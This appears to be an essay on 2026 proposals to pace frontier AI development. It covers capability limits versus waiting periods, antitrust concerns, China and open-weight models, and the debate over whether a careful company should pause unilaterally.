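The strongest argument for a shared limit is that nobody falls behind competitors by obeying it. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a version of this argument in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

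The letter's word "pace" was chosen carefully. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on what he took it to mean. Eth compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it, at least until somebody can turn the engine off. People who want rapid progress in medicine can therefore sign the same letter as people who fear extinction. The two groups would probably disagree about how fast AI development should go, and the letter did not set a limit.

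Amodei took up the term in September with a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn enough from models to make extra time useful.

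Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed his call for a slowdown, but none of them agreed to a particular limit. Each could support slowing down in general while expecting someone else to go first.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Companies would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and the limit would rise only after they showed that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

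OpenAI's limits would work as a series of shared tripwires, so they need an agreed measure of ability, an agreed standard for safeguards and somebody to apply both. They could also erase a company's lead. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival when it reaches a limit, and needs six months to show that its safeguards are adequate. The rival will catch up two months before the leader may continue. Under a common waiting period, both companies wait after each model, so the gap between them changes much less. The leader should therefore prefer waiting periods, while a company that is behind should prefer limits on ability.

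Limits on ability may still be a good idea. A careful leader might accept losing its lead if it knew nobody could overtake it by being careless. But the leader would have a strong reason to dispute the measurement or to rush its safety case, the documented argument that its safeguards are adequate.

Lifland and his colleagues doubt that regulators can rely on such arguments yet, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments. They would instead limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, but the limit would have to fall as methods improved.

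### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competition law makes it risky for companies to arrange any of this privately. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over the calls for a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. An agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers in much the same way as an agreement to raise prices.

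The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives do not establish one. If the companies signed a contract setting a common 90-day wait, the agreement would be much easier to prove. The companies might argue that the wait prevented a disaster, but they would be making that argument in court after the fact.

Amodei had already called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use a safety exemption to divide up a market.

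A law that requires every company to wait avoids most of the problem. The companies would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal with each other, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation. This is one reason to prefer Amodei's proposed statute to a voluntary version. But Congress would have to pass the statute before a fast takeoff started.

### China and downloadable models

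An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would slow down only as much as the American lead allows, and protect that lead with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

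Whether the American lead is long enough depends on how much time safety requires. If a few months of testing would remove most of the danger, the United States could do it without an international agreement and still stay ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

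Amodei also wants talks with China, and the White House has taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful after something goes wrong, but a joint speed limit would also need inspectors or some technical way to see how the other side was using its chips.

Waiting periods are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. A wait would have to come before the weights were published, because a government can order a developer to wait but cannot make everyone who has a copy do so. A downloaded model doesn't supply the enormous number of chips needed for a takeoff, so the main concern is other well-equipped laboratories that could use it for their own research.

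The gap may shrink by less than the full length of an American slowdown, because some developers train their models partly on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If American companies release their best models later, those developers have to wait for better answers to learn from. A pause in releases could therefore slow some followers too, but a pause that applied only to internal research would not do so directly.

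### Should one company stop alone?

While governments consider shared limits, each company still has to decide what to do. In autumn 2026, the writer Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay about people who say that careful companies should stop immediately. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that SURA means companies worried about the dangers must stop even if others will continue, their employees should quit, and a worried country should restrict AI without waiting for its rivals.

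Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the most careful companies. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and that many of the futures that go well are ones where it failed. In those futures, it matters who is in the lead. Under what he calls Plan C, careful companies stay ahead until AI is about to become dangerous, then use up their lead making it safe. If they have all stopped by then, less careful companies will make the decisions.

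His argument depends on how much a careful leader improves the odds and how much stopping would raise the chance of a global pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 20 percent chance of happening and would give a 90 percent chance of a good outcome. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent if a careful company leads and 30 percent if it has stopped. If the careful company keeps going, the overall chance of a good outcome is 58 percent, so stopping would do better only if it raised the chance of a pause above 47 percent. If a careful leader improves the odds only from 30 to 35 percent, that threshold falls to 27 percent.

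The argument for continuing therefore depends heavily on how much good a careful leader could do near the end, which in turn depends on the size of its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is likely to have less than a month of lead time it can use. If that is right, Plan C amounts to a few weeks of hurried safety research. If Lifland is right that the work needs years, even Amodei's "few months" would make little difference.

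Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is the best plan and accepts that we cannot count on getting one, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks the plans compete less than Alexander believes. Even if the world should prepare for both, it does not follow that a particular employee should stay at a laboratory. He is unsure whether reasonable forms of SURA hurt or help Plan C, but expects that they help on balance.

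Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the kind of reasoning behind Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he cites a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Any company can believe it is the careful one and must therefore win, but if they all do, they create the race that each of them says it fears. Buterin considers the careful version of the plan functionally the same as openly nationalist calls for America to get there first.

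The history of the leading companies makes this hard to dismiss. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a safer rival, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders. Both companies are now building AI while saying it could be catastrophic. But Buterin's principle doesn't tell a company what to do once others have refused to follow it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply from Alexander that focuses on this case. Alexander wants countries to avoid wars, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil. He favors mutual nuclear disarmament but opposes one side disarming alone.

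Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out an important difference: an AI company's own product might destroy the world, and Ukraine's army poses no such threat. He imagines a government that discovers two militias, one planning a coup and the other planning to seize power before the first can and restore democracy later. After stopping the first, the government would hardly reward the second. Pace's example is closer to the fear that even a careful company could lose control of its AI, while Alexander's are closer to the fear that a careless company will do something a careful one would have avoided. People who disagree about how likely alignment is to succeed will find different examples convincing.

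Häggström's moral case is that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. This argument is powerful for someone who thinks that Anthropic's next few models could be fatal. But if Anthropic is three months ahead and stops, a rival that carries on reaches the same point about three months later, which is roughly the 84 days that Häggström himself found so inadequate. Stopping would gain much more time only if it changed what other companies and governments do.

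So it matters whether the company could change its mind. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a conditional pause, in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others do not follow. The company could start on its own terms, without first negotiating a definition that suits everyone. Irving thinks Alexander's objections fail against this version because it limits how much a careful company can lose.

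A conditional pause would still require judgment. Irving points out that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about each other's intentions, so persuading them to adopt one is not always easier than persuading them simply to pause. A fixed end date would help. Anthropic could, for example, stop capabilities research for 60 days and announce that it would resume on day 61 unless OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also stopped and let evaluators confirm it. Anthropic would know its largest possible loss in advance, and the chief executives who endorsed a slowdown in September would have to say whether they would join one.
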